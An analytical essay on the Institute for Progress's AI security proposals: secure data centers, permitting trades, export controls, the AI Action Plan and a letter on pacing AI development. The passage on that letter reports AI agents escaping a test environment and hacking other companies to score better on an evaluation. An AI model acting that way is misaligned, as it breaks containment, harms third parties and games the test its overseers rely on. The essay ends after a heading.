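# How the Institute for Progress ties AI security to American innovation

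## The Institute for Progress and its case for shaping AI progress

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on how the United States funds science, admits skilled immigrants, builds infrastructure and develops new technology. Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney (2022) announced its launch in *Progress Is a Policy Choice* and said its mission was to "accelerate scientific, technological, and industrial progress while safeguarding humanity's future." They began with metascience (the study of how to fund and organize research), high-skilled immigration and biosecurity. Their biosecurity proposals were mostly for things to build rather than prohibitions: sequencing that spots new viruses, wastewater surveillance, and factories ready to make mRNA vaccines. An emerging technology team later took up AI. IFP's *Team* page lists Tim Fist as the team's director and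 Tao Burga, Tim Hwang and Saif Khan among the technology fellows. Miles Brundage, a non-resident senior fellow, used to lead policy research at OpenAI, according to his IFP profile.

Foundations pay for IFP. In October 2021, before IFP launched, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) recommended a grant of $2,215,000 over 18 months. *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund* (Berger and Reid, 2025) lists the foundation among IFP's founding donors. InfluenceWatch reports that nearly all the foundation's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, names other early backers, including the Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried, and Patrick and John Collison. IFP accepts no donations from corporations or foreign governments, which rules out direct gifts from AI companies.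 Coefficient Giving also funds work on the risks of advanced AI. Critics of the abundance movement have attacked its donors.

Abundance is the political view that rules and weak institutions keep housing, energy and technology scarce, and that policy should make building easier. Progress studies is the study of what causes scientific, technological and economic progress and how to get more of it. According to Berger and Reid, abundance advocates work mostly on policy, while people in progress studies pay more attention to the underlying science, innovation and entrepreneurship. IFP draws on both. Stapp and Watney also borrowed effective altruism's test of choosing problems that are important, neglected and tractable, which helps explain why IFP is concerned about both slow permits and engineered pandemics.

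In "Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification," an IFP proposal, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple call for verification technology in AI hardware to build trust and limit misuse. They frame it as a way to spread AI faster, but the same technology could appear under a title about preventing misuse.

AI security means guarding AI systems against theft, sabotage and misuse, while AI safety also covers harm from a system's own behavior. For example, a data center that keeps foreign spies from copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is a security project, and a tool that probes a model for goals it learned in training is a safety project. The Institute for Progress invited pitches for both in January 2026 and filed both under the heading "Strengthening Security."

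### The argument of "Preparing for Launch"

In August 2025 the Institute for Progress published "Preparing for Launch," an essay by Fist, Burga and Hwang. It introduces The Launch Sequence, a collection that began with 16 proposals for AI projects in science and security. Stripped down, their argument runs like this:

1. The order in which AI capabilities arrive may matter as much as which capabilities arrive.
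2. Markets, left alone, will supply too few of AI's public benefits and too few defenses against its dangers.
3. The United States can change the order, and no other strong democracy can.
4. Therefore the United States should speed up beneficial and defensive projects that would otherwise come late or never.

The claim about order goes back to IFP's founding. Stapp and Watney used it in 2022 mainly to argue that new technologies should be developed in a liberal democracy, because early choices shape what a technology becomes. Fist, Burga and Hwang apply it to timing. AI that could help design a deadly virus could also help detect one, and AI that can break into a computer system can also find and patch the hole, so much depends on which use matures first. AI also advances unevenly. It moves fast where data is plentiful and answers are easy to check, as in software, and slowly where every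 test needs an expensive experiment, as in particle physics. Opening up a dataset early might therefore reverse the order in which attack and defense develop in a field. The essay's closest evidence for this is a case where defenders got ahead on a single flaw, rather than across a field. Google's Big Sleep agent found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that attackers already knew about, and defenders patched it in time.

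The claim about markets has better support. Companies have little reason to build AI that replicates published studies or investigates treatments nobody can patent. They have some reason to prevent misuse of their models, but the public would bear most of the damage. In *Operation Patchlight* (2025), one of the collected proposals, Brundage explains the problem for open-source software. A criminal can make millions from one ransomware attack, while each of the many users gains little from fixing the bug that allows it and counts on someone else to find it. Fist, Burga and Hwang also blame government. They complain that drug approvals are slow and that lead researchers spend almost half their time on grant paperwork, so part of their remedy is deregulation.

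The evidence for the claim that Washington can change the order is historical. President Roosevelt classified fission research in 1942, and nuclear weapons then spread more slowly than most experts expected. The Human Genome Project put gene sequences in the public domain, which helped prevent broad patents on them. Operation Warp Speed delivered an mRNA vaccine against COVID in nine months. But the government was a principal funder or buyer in all three cases. Private money dominates AI, and Fist, Burga and Hwang concede that almost any proposal looks small beside it. Their second tool is export controls, legal limits on selling advanced chips abroad, which they expect to prolong the American lead but not to preserve it forever.

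Even if all of this is true, the conclusion does not quite follow. If the order is what matters, a government can improve it by speeding up defense or by holding back offense, and the premises don't favor either. The authors prefer speed because they also believe that delay itself harms people and that central control is brittle.

### What IFP borrows, and where it departs

Differential technology development is the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that defenses arrive first. IFP adopts this idea, along with a political concern from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Fist, Burga and Hwang read Buterin's 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" as a warning that the response to a dangerous technology can itself be a disaster if it makes people give up their democratic values or concentrates power. Buterin therefore proposes defensive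 accelerationism, which means building defensive technologies quickly while avoiding centralized control. By contrast, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2019 that ubiquitous surveillance or a single world power might be the only protection once destructive technology is widely available.

IFP's program is in some tension with Buterin's warning. It relies on one national government to steer AI progress, and The Launch Sequence includes a plan for government-owned data centers that only vetted people may enter. Fist, Burga and Hwang warn against centralization but do not say how much of it their projects would cause.

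They break with differential technology development, arguing that in its original form it considers only the risks of new technologies and so "neglects the massive benefits" of getting them sooner. Half of all children once died before adulthood, and science and wealth changed that. They cite a list by Jacob Trefethen, a global health grantmaker, of medical technologies such as a malaria vaccine and a tuberculosis vaccine for adults, which together would save around 3.6 million lives a year but are unlikely to arrive within five years.

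The correction is valid, but the 3.6 million figure measures what the world loses for lack of certain medicines, not what it would lose if AI developers slowed down. The obstacles the essay describes in medicine are weak commercial incentives, locked-up data and slow approval. Removing them would not require looser regulation of frontier AI, and leaving AI alone could still mean waiting decades for the vaccines. Using the figure to argue against slowing AI would require an estimate of how much sooner faster AI would deliver the medicines, which the essay does not give.

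Fist, Burga and Hwang report that safety proposals are criticized for relying on "brittle, top-down control," such as requiring a license for every model above a threshold of training compute (the amount of computation used to train it). They call the criticism valid without arguing for it. Their reason is probably the one they give a few lines later, that safety researchers have paid too little attention to a world in which dangerous capabilities spread widely. A threshold covers only developers who train at great scale, so it becomes less effective as the same capability requires less compute. That is a good objection to licensing as a permanent defense, but it has less force against licensing as a way to gain time, which is roughly the purpose export controls serve in their argument. They don't dismiss the worry behind such proposals. They write that misuse and misalignment (AI systems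 pursuing unintended goals) could do real harm soon, while technical research on the problem makes up about 2 percent of AI papers and gets roughly $100 million a year.

### Cybersecurity and biosecurity

Fist, Burga and Hwang do not think that faster defense is enough in every field. In cybersecurity, they argue, it "may be sufficient," because the capabilities that automate attacks can also automate defense, and defenders can deploy them quickly. In parts of biosecurity, they see value in germicidal far-ultraviolet lamps and adaptable vaccines, but think the worst pandemics would spread faster than these could be deployed, so some biological capabilities also need to be restricted.

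The cases differ in how fast a defense reaches the people it protects, and on that measure cybersecurity looks worse than the essay allows. Brundage reports that hospital equipment takes 491 days on average to receive a critical security update. AI may find and fix a flaw in an afternoon, but if the hospital installs the fix sixteen months later, attackers will have had the same AI for all of that time. Sella Nevo, who wrote the collection's proposal on protecting AI systems, makes the same point about AI tools generally in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the Institute for Progress, writing that attackers can use a new tool at once while defenders first need evaluation, approval and coordination. The claim that speed may suffice holds for writing patches but is doubtful for installing them, at least in the hospitals and utilities that IFP most wants to protect.

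The biosecurity case is stronger, partly because its claims are more modest. Simon Grimm's proposal in the collection, also from the Institute for Progress, shows what the defensive half could do. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would sequence all the genetic material in its samples to detect viruses nobody had thought to test for. In Grimm's simulations, nasal swabs from travelers at 20 airports would reveal a new respiratory pathogen before it had infected 0.015 percent of air travelers. The airport program would cost $44 million, and the whole federal system up to $100 million a year. Early detection is valuable, but people would still need masks, clean air and vaccines.

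For the restrictive half, the authors single out companies that make DNA to order, which they say should screen sequences and verify customers. Later, in June 2026, IFP and the Foundation for American Innovation organized an open letter urging Congress to require screening of commercial DNA orders, according to that month's *IFP Update*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. So IFP asks for binding rules when it thinks defense will come too late. But this rule would bind DNA sellers and not restrict AI developers, which may be one reason the heads of three AI companies could sign.

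### Three security projects and their progress

Some projects in *The Launch Sequence* have moved quickly, mostly the science ones. IFP says Watney's proposal for X-Labs, independent research organizations with large, flexible grants, inspired a National Science Foundation program. The January 2026 *IFP Update* puts that program at up to $1 billion over five years. *The Launch Sequence* listed the same seven security projects in about September 2026 as in August 2025, but had gained one science project.

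*The Great Refactor* (2025), by Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry, proposes using AI to rewrite 100 million lines of open-source code in the programming language Rust before 2030. Much critical software is written in C and C++, which allow memory errors that account for around 70 percent of the vulnerabilities in that code. Rust's compiler enforces strict memory rules before a program runs. A time-limited nonprofit with a staff of tens would choose widely used libraries with few maintainers and good tests, translate them with AI, check that the new versions behave like the old ones, and persuade people to switch. Bradley and Sastry estimate the cost at about $100 million over five years, with $50–75 million from the government.

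That comes to a dollar a line. Wallach (2026), in a keynote at a computer security conference, cited an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. The plan depends on AI closing nearly all of that gap, and Bradley and Sastry accept that human review has become the slow step. They expect savings of about $2 billion, assuming that an exploited flaw costs $4.8 million, a fix costs $3,000, attackers exploit 0.5 percent of flaws, and 70 percent of flaws concern memory. That total implies about one vulnerability per thousand lines of code. Even if that rate is several times too high, the project would pay for itself, provided that people adopt the new code.

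By January 2026, Bradley had received grants from the Institute for Progress and other philanthropic funders to explore founding a nonprofit for the work. Exploring the idea is well short of having the organization he and Sastry described. According to daily.dev's summary, an article in *IEEE Spectrum* still lists raising the $100 million among the project's challenges.

Brundage's Operation Patchlight is much larger. Bradley and Sastry would replace old code, while Brundage would use AI to find and fix its flaws. Nonprofits would get $1.4 billion over three years to do this for critical open-source software, and another $1 billion would go to companies and nonprofits that build AI assistants for the people who run hospital and power plant networks. AI companies would contribute at least $1 billion a year, for five years, in free or discounted use of their models. Brundage suggests that the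 government reward them with quicker approval of data center sites, a trade similar to IFP's plan for Special Compute Zones. The funding for AI assistants directly addresses the 491-day problem, which makes Patchlight the better answer to the weak point in the cybersecurity case. IFP's January 2026 list of proposals with "real-world traction" does not include it.

Nevo proposes protecting the AI systems themselves in data centers built to Security Level 5, or SL5. This is the highest of five levels defined in earlier work at the research institute RAND, and it is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The Defense and Energy departments and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, would first study whether such a data center is feasible. Small prototypes would follow that could run trained models but not train them from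 scratch. The government would own the full-scale facilities, which would cost tens of billions of dollars, and public-private partnerships would run them. Nevo asks the government to create "optionality," which means developing the tools now and deciding later whether to use them. He argues that this does not in itself slow AI down.

That is true, but it postpones the conflict between speed and security until someone has to switch the protections on. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives an idea of how much those protections could restrict a data center's use. Its researchers designed an SL5 facility that could be built today with proven technology, but they acknowledge that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for general use. They recommend it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

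Of the three projects, SL5 has drawn the most visible technical work. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May. In August the National Institute of Standards and Technology released draft recommendations on AI data center security. These carry out part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. It is unclear how much credit IFP can take for this work, since the idea of SL5 came from RAND and several groups were already working on it. The work has so far produced documents, not the buildings Nevo asked for. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, judges that current best practice at AI companies falls short of SL5, and that on the present path the companies will probably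 not reach it before AI systems can automate AI research.

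## Faster data center construction in exchange for stronger security

AI companies could guard their models much better than they do. Tim Fist and Arnab Datta, the Institute for Progress's director of infrastructure policy, offer an explanation for why they don't in the last part of *Compute in America* (2024), a series on building AI data centers in the United States that IFP announced in June 2024 and finished in early 2025. They propose that the government help companies build enormous data centers quickly and, in return, require the companies to protect them against the best foreign hackers.

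AI security is a market failure, meaning that companies pursuing their own interests leave the public worse off. Fist and Datta point out in the Institute for Progress proposal that training a leading model takes huge amounts of money and energy, but a thief can use a stolen one for comparatively little. A company whose weights are stolen loses part of its lead, while the public may face a hostile military that uses the model, and the company doesn't bear that harm. Competition adds to the problem, since a company that spent enough to stop China's top state-backed hackers would risk falling behind rivals that didn't. Companies also lack some of the necessary expertise and would need help from intelligence agencies.

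Fist and Datta base their claim that companies underinvest in security on a 2024 RAND report by Nevo and colleagues, who judged that stopping sophisticated attackers would take far more than companies were on course to spend. Fist and Datta don't show that racing is the cause. If companies neglect security because it would delay them, they mainly need compensation. But if they neglect it because the harm would fall on other people, they will take the compensation and do as little as they can, so the government would have to keep checking their security.

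### How a Special Compute Zone would work

In exchange for stronger security, Fist and Datta would offer companies fast access to power, which AI developers badly want and the government can partly provide. A Special Compute Zone would be an area where companies could quickly build training clusters (groups of computers that work together to train a model) of at least 5 gigawatts. Five gigawatts is the output of several nuclear plants and about 50 times the size of the largest cluster when they wrote. Training doesn't have to happen near customers, so the zones could go wherever power is easiest to build, such as federal land, the sites of retiring coal plants or areas with good geothermal resources.

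A White House "czar" would coordinate the work, and agencies would list the land and power equipment they could offer. The government would then speed up permits. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) makes agencies study the environmental effects of major federal actions, such as approving a data center on federal land. Fist and Datta want to exempt steps that do little physical harm, such as design work and early purchases of materials, so that federal loans could pay for them before the full review ends.

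The strongest powers would come from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The president could order manufacturers to fill data center orders for gas turbines and transformers before other orders. The government could also lend money or promise to buy a plant's output. Fist and Datta think the law might let agencies waive environmental review and override local zoning, though they acknowledge that projects under it have so far had to go through NEPA review.

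In return, companies would have to meet a list of existing federal standards. One is the highest level of the Defense Department's certification for contractors, which is meant to stop state-sponsored hackers. Another is the baseline for cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data. A third limits each person and program to the data a task requires. Fist and Datta admit that these standards would not stop the most sophisticated attackers, so they also ask for direct government involvement:

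- The FBI, the National Security Agency and others would screen people with access to sensitive hardware or data.
- A team from military, intelligence and law enforcement agencies would regularly try to break into the data centers, using the most advanced attacks known.
- Intelligence agencies would track shipments of equipment and inspect devices before they entered a site.

Fist and Datta cite a CHIPS Act rule as a precedent for this trade. Chipmakers that took federal money under the act had to promise not to expand certain advanced manufacturing in countries such as China, and the Commerce Department could take the money back if they broke that promise. A permit is harder to take back once the data center is running, and Fist and Datta don't say what would happen to a company that got its permits and later let its security weaken.

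The Institute for Progress also uses national security in its legal case for speed. It expects courts to defer to the government on defense projects, and it suggests using secrecy rules to keep parts of environmental reviews from the public, which would leave opponents less to sue over. It would be hard to defend letting a data center skip public review on national security grounds if its models were easy to steal, so the security requirements help justify the fast permits as well as being a condition of them.

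### What a month of delay costs

The proposal's own figures show why companies should care more about getting power soon than about getting it cheaply. Building a data center cost about $45,000 for each H100, Nvidia's previous-generation AI chip. Over a four-year life that comes to $11,250 a year. Electricity for the same chip costs about $552 a year, assuming 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, a chip that runs at 80 percent of its 700-watt peak, and another quarter for cooling and other overheads:

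0.7 kW × 0.8 × 1.25 × 8,760 hours × $0.09 ≈ $552

Doubling the price of power would cost the owner another $552 a year. Getting the power one month late would cost a twelfth of $11,250, or about $940, which would pay for 20 months of electricity at the original price.

The cost for a whole 5-gigawatt site is this reference's own calculation, not IFP's. It applies the same assumptions to every chip:

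- Peak power per chip, with overheads: 700 W × 1.25 = 875 W
- Chips on the site: 5 GW ÷ 875 W ≈ 5.7 million
- Cost of the site: 5.7 million × $45,000 ≈ $257 billion
- One month out of 48: about $5.4 billion
- Electricity for that month: about $0.26 billion

The result is probably too high. The 700 watts cover only the chip, and a server also has processors, memory and networking equipment. If these doubled the power needed per chip, the site would hold half as many, and an idle month would cost $2.7 billion. Part of the $45,000 also pays for buildings that last longer than four years. In an earlier part of its series, the Institute for Progress expects a 5-gigawatt cluster in 2030 to contain closer to one million chips. At the H100 figure, a month without power would cost about $0.9 billion, although chips that use so much electricity each would surely cost more. These estimates all assume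 the chips have already arrived. A company that knows its power will be late can delay the purchase, but then it loses time against its competitors.

Even at the low end, the government has something valuable to offer. A company gains from the trade if

(months saved by federal help − months lost to security work) × value of a month > cost of the security

Suppose federal help saved six months and the security work added two. At $2.7 billion a month, the company would come out ahead as long as security cost less than about $11 billion. But Fist and Datta estimate neither the cost of the security nor the delay it would cause. The time saved is also uncertain. Faster permits save no time if the project is waiting for a turbine, and the largest turbine maker, GE Vernova, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. The deal also has to be better than the company's best alternative, which may be a private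 site that needs few federal permits.

### The January and July 2025 orders

President Biden tried a version of this trade before Fist and Datta had finished describing theirs. On January 14, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). It directed the Defense and Energy departments to each find at least three sites on their land, if possible, and lease them to companies for data centers that could train frontier models. Construction was to start by January 2026, with full operation by the end of 2027. Agencies also had to speed up permitting and look for spare capacity on the grid.

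The leases required tenants to follow government-chosen standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, which explicitly covered model weights. Tenants also had to sign an agreement letting the AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluate their models for national security risks. They had to disclose their investors and keep out any that the government considered dangerous. Bidders had to submit plans for controlling access to the site, and the Defense Department had a year to write rules for protecting the hardware and set penalties for breaking them. Biden required officials to include the lease terms only as far as they judged them consistent with their legal authority and the public interest.

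Fist and Datta thought the order's security terms were too weak and its permitting plan was too thin. They also objected to its requirement that data centers run on new clean power, because they expected gas turbines to supply much of the electricity in the near term. They asked President Trump for a new order to fix all three problems.

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), which revoked Biden's order.

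| | Biden, January 2025 | Trump, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Companies that win leases on federal sites | Data center projects above 100 megawatts, on federal or private land |
| Environmental review | Dedicated staff, a shared review, existing exemptions | New exemptions; federal finance below half of a project's cost presumed outside NEPA |
| Money | Companies pay all costs | Possible loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements |
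| Power | New clean power, matched hour by hour | No clean power rule; gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment qualifies |
| Security standards for sites and weights | Required in leases | None |
| Government evaluation of models | Required in leases | None |
| Investors | Disclosure and limits | None |

The July order has only general language on security. Financial support must be consistent with protecting national security, and leases on military bases are subject to "security and force protection considerations." The administration dealt with data center security separately, in its AI Action Plan and the draft recommendations that followed.

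So Fist and Datta got much of the construction help they wanted, though not the czar or the Defense Production Act powers, and the order contained none of the security requirements. The new policy also makes it harder to revive their proposal to trade construction help for security. Biden had offered help to a few companies that accepted conditions, but because Trump offered it to nearly anyone planning a large data center, companies have little reason to accept conditions for it later.

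IFP's influence on either order is inferred rather than documented. The second part of *Compute in America*, published in October 2024, argued that new power plants would do little good if data centers stayed insecure. Less than three months later, Biden's order similarly paired faster construction with stronger security. But in the ChinaTalk interview *Energy*, a former National Security Council official describes leading the White House work on AI infrastructure and developing the order. The official may have read IFP's work or reached the idea independently. The July order matches several of IFP's requests, but developers had their own reasons to want gas turbines and faster permits.

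An article in C3 News Magazine uses IFP's term "Special Compute Zones" without IFP's conditions. It calls for zones on Energy Department land, where the department could override other authorities on siting and permits, and ranks getting power quickly above the program's other priorities.

### What federal sites have asked for since

The July order did not prevent agencies from writing security terms into individual leases. In April 2025 the Department of Energy asked for views on 16 possible sites. In July it chose four of them, Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina, according to its *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*. It then invited bids for each. *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie,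 lists the main criteria as technological readiness, financial viability and permitting plans.

According to *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025), the department named "secure" computing infrastructure as one of its objectives in Idaho, which is much vaguer than a standard for protecting weights. The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which covers Oak Ridge, is more specific about bidders. It prohibits "entities of concern," requires bidders to disclose foreign connections, and provides for a review of risks to research, technology and economic security. These checks resemble the investor rules in Biden's order. The department also kept the right to add any requirement it considers necessary to make a lease comply with law and its own policies, so it could still demand strong protection for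 models.

In August 2026, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the Department of Energy was not, for now, accepting the data center proposals it had solicited for Oak Ridge and had turned to sites in Ohio and Kentucky.

The Kentucky project is a better test. In July 2026 the department announced a 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah, with more than $100 billion of private investment. The investment firm Brookfield will develop the data center, and the energy company NextEra will build the power supply. McCracken County (2026), where the site lies, expects it to run computation for America's most advanced AI companies, so the models there would be worth stealing. But the department's announcement, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), covers jobs, electricity prices and winning the AI race without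 mentioning AI security conditions. The lease could still contain conditions the department has not publicized.

The government still has time to ask for stronger security at Savannah River. In July 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease there for a data center with 2 gigawatts of its own generation, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). The agency maintains the country's nuclear weapons, so it knows more than most landlords about keeping secrets from foreign governments.

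### How much leverage remains

A company will accept conditions only if federal help is better than what it can arrange itself, and large AI companies can arrange a lot. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, put spending on compute clusters by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion in a single year. Federal sites have offered these companies less than Fist and Datta had in mind. *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that tenants in Idaho get land but must find their own electricity, water rights and fiber connections. The sites are not obviously fast either. The Department of Energy asked for bids at Paducah in late 2025 and expects construction to finish in 2031.

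Federal land does become more valuable as more towns refuse data centers, which lets the government ask for more in return. Part of the Oak Ridge site is exempt from local zoning, and officials are using federal land partly to overcome local opposition to data centers, according to *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), from the Society of Environmental Journalists. The government would also keep some control after a lease is signed. The Idaho terms foresee at least ten years of operation, with a formal review before any renewal, and at Oak Ridge the department can end a lease under conditions set in the lease. It could make a serious security failure one of those conditions, which would help with the problem of companies that promise security and then neglect it.

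The government could also offer priority for turbine deliveries. If manufacturers really have no capacity until the 2030s, that might be worth more than any permit, even to a company building on private land. But until factories expand, delivering a turbine to one buyer sooner delays another buyer, which may be a utility that serves homes.

Even a generous offer would protect only the companies that accept it, and a foreign intelligence service needs to steal only one frontier model. If two leading companies build in secure zones and a third builds privately with weaker protection, the third becomes the target, and the public is not much safer. Fist and Datta expect companies to train models in remote zones but run them in data centers closer to customers, which means copying the weights into other buildings. They would impose security requirements on the "users" of the new data centers as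 well as the builders. Those requirements could cover copies of the weights held elsewhere, but Fist and Datta don't say that they would.

Both gaps are reasons to require strong security at every data center that holds a frontier model, whether or not its owner wants federal help. A requirement would fit the market-failure argument better than a voluntary trade, because no American company could gain on its rivals by spending less on security. The government could start by designating data centers as critical infrastructure, a status that triggers federal coordination and security standards. It has not done so, and the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that no federal agency is therefore responsible for analyzing the new risks data centers bring. Designation would also cover data centers on private land, but it would not give companies faster access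 to power, so they would have less reason to support it.

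## American leadership as a reason for safety measures

The Institute for Progress also asks for AI security measures unrelated to construction, so it can't offer companies faster permits in exchange. It usually argues that the United States needs these measures to stay ahead of China.

In March 2025 the Institute for Progress (2025) responded to the Trump administration's request for ideas for an AI Action Plan with proposals in six areas: data centers and energy, open-source AI, ambitious research projects, model evaluation, immigration of AI talent, and export controls. In April Fist (2025) presented many of the same proposals at a congressional hearing on DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had surprised Washington that winter by giving away models nearly as good as the best American ones. Fist said this was no "Sputnik moment" because DeepSeek's models were about eight months behind and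 the company relied on American chips and research.

### The 2025 requests and the AI Action Plan

IFP wanted the AI Safety Institute to concentrate on national security and report directly to the officials responsible for it. The institute's staff would study unreleased American models as well as foreign ones and predict what they meant for national security. Fist argued for this because the government had at first relied on DeepSeek's own account of what its models could do.

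Fist proposed "pre-deployment hardening." A company whose new model could break into software would warn the government and the operators of critical infrastructure, then use the model to find and patch the flaws. IFP did not ask for the power to stop a company from releasing a model. Fist doubted that tests before release would keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, because other developers would soon release models that had them.

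IFP proposed several large federal research projects. One, on the scale of the Human Genome Project, would study how AI models work internally, a field called interpretability. Others would develop tamper-resistant chips, software with a mathematical proof that it has no bugs, and a pilot data center at Security Level 4, one step below SL5. IFP argued that companies neglect such work because they are looking for commercial applications, and that reliable models would help American companies sell abroad and let the armed forces adopt AI faster. The military reason supports only part of what safety researchers want, since an army that hopes to deploy a model may be less eager to fund research that could show nobody should deploy it.

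The case for export controls depends most on American leadership. Fist called them the main and perhaps only obstacle to China matching American AI. IFP wanted to restrict chips such as Nvidia's H20, which is weaker than the best chips at training models but good at running them. It also wanted to narrow a loophole that let most foreign companies buy up to 1,700 advanced chips a year without a license. Sixty shell companies could use the loophole to buy about 100,000 chips, as many as the largest data centers then under construction would hold.

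IFP admitted that broad bans reduce American companies' sales and encourage foreign competitors. It therefore suggested looser limits for chips with built-in protections, such as a feature that reveals a chip's location. The trade resembles the one offered in Special Compute Zones, but the incentive is more sales for chipmakers rather than faster construction.

The administration published its plan in July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, allows a comparison:

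| | IFP's request | The administration's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | A national security mission for the AI Safety Institute | The institute's successor evaluates American and foreign models for national security risks |
| Research | A very large interpretability project, with prizes | A program on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency |
| Secure data centers | A pilot at Security Level 4 | Technical standards, no pilot |
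| Chip location | Looser export limits for chips that report it | Officials explore ways to verify it |
| H20 and similar chips | New restrictions | Nothing |
| Export enforcement | More money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls | More monitoring abroad, no mention of money |
| Immigration | Easier visas and green cards for AI talent | Nothing |

These matches don't show that IFP persuaded anyone. MacKenzie's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* lists export controls, interpretability research and national security evaluations among the proposals that another group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had sent the administration. In its *IST Statement on President Trump's AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology also recognized issues it had raised.

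The title of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan begins "Winning the Race," yet safety advocates were pleasantly surprised by the plan and praised its interpretability and control research, according to Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*. The administration justified that research much as IFP had, by arguing that defense needs predictable AI. So a government that wants to win the AI race will accept some safety research if there is a national security reason for it.

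Justifying safety measures by American leadership also seems to affect how the government uses its powers. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with its British counterpart, a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. All three models are Chinese. CAISI may test American models without publishing the results, but an agency whose public purpose is to understand rivals has less reason to publish unfavorable findings about American companies.

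IFP has fared worst on chip exports. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain that the United States has approved sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Leadership is a weak argument here because supporters of chip sales can also use it. They can reply that America leads when the world runs on American technology, which is the administration's own case for exporting AI to allies.

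### The letter on pacing and IFP's reply

Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote their August 2026 report in reply to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies. A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies to score better on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

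The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they wanted the ability to slow down if it ever becomes necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Willison (2026) puts the number of signatures at 1,324. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reprinted a first-day count that put the signatories at about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

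Fist and colleagues say that the letter depends on three claims, for which it gives little justification, and they examine each.

They find some support for the claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research. The length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every seven months. On an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent in roughly the time two human researchers needed to improve it by 23 percent. The research organization METR, using a simple model, forecasts that AI will do over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. It is less clear whether automation already makes AI improve faster. Anthropic's tests of its Mythos models suggested it does, but in August 2026 independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI did not yet show a speedup.

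The claim that automation would be dangerous rests more on argument than on data. If AI capabilities jumped every week, people would have less time to build defenses against engineered viruses, and companies might become unable to monitor their own models. One company could also gain far more powerful AI than anyone else. Fist and colleagues consider these risks plausible and serious, though hard to measure.

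They are most cautious about the claim that pacing is a good response. The word is vague, and slower progress could delay new medicines. But they also think that a government with no plan might react to a crisis with something worse, such as a ban on new data centers. They therefore want preparation now, and propose that any policy should:

- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
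- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little or bring clear benefits even if the risks turn out to be small;
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
- avoid creating regulatory powers that someone is likely to misuse.

They call policies that pass this test "low-regret." The test covers the regret of acting on a danger that turns out to be small, but not the regret of only preparing for one that turns out to be large. It would therefore almost always rule out slowing AI today. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom thezvi quotes, objected to the letter on similar grounds. He wrote that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about its safety as much as experts disagree about AI destroying civilization.

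### If-then pacing

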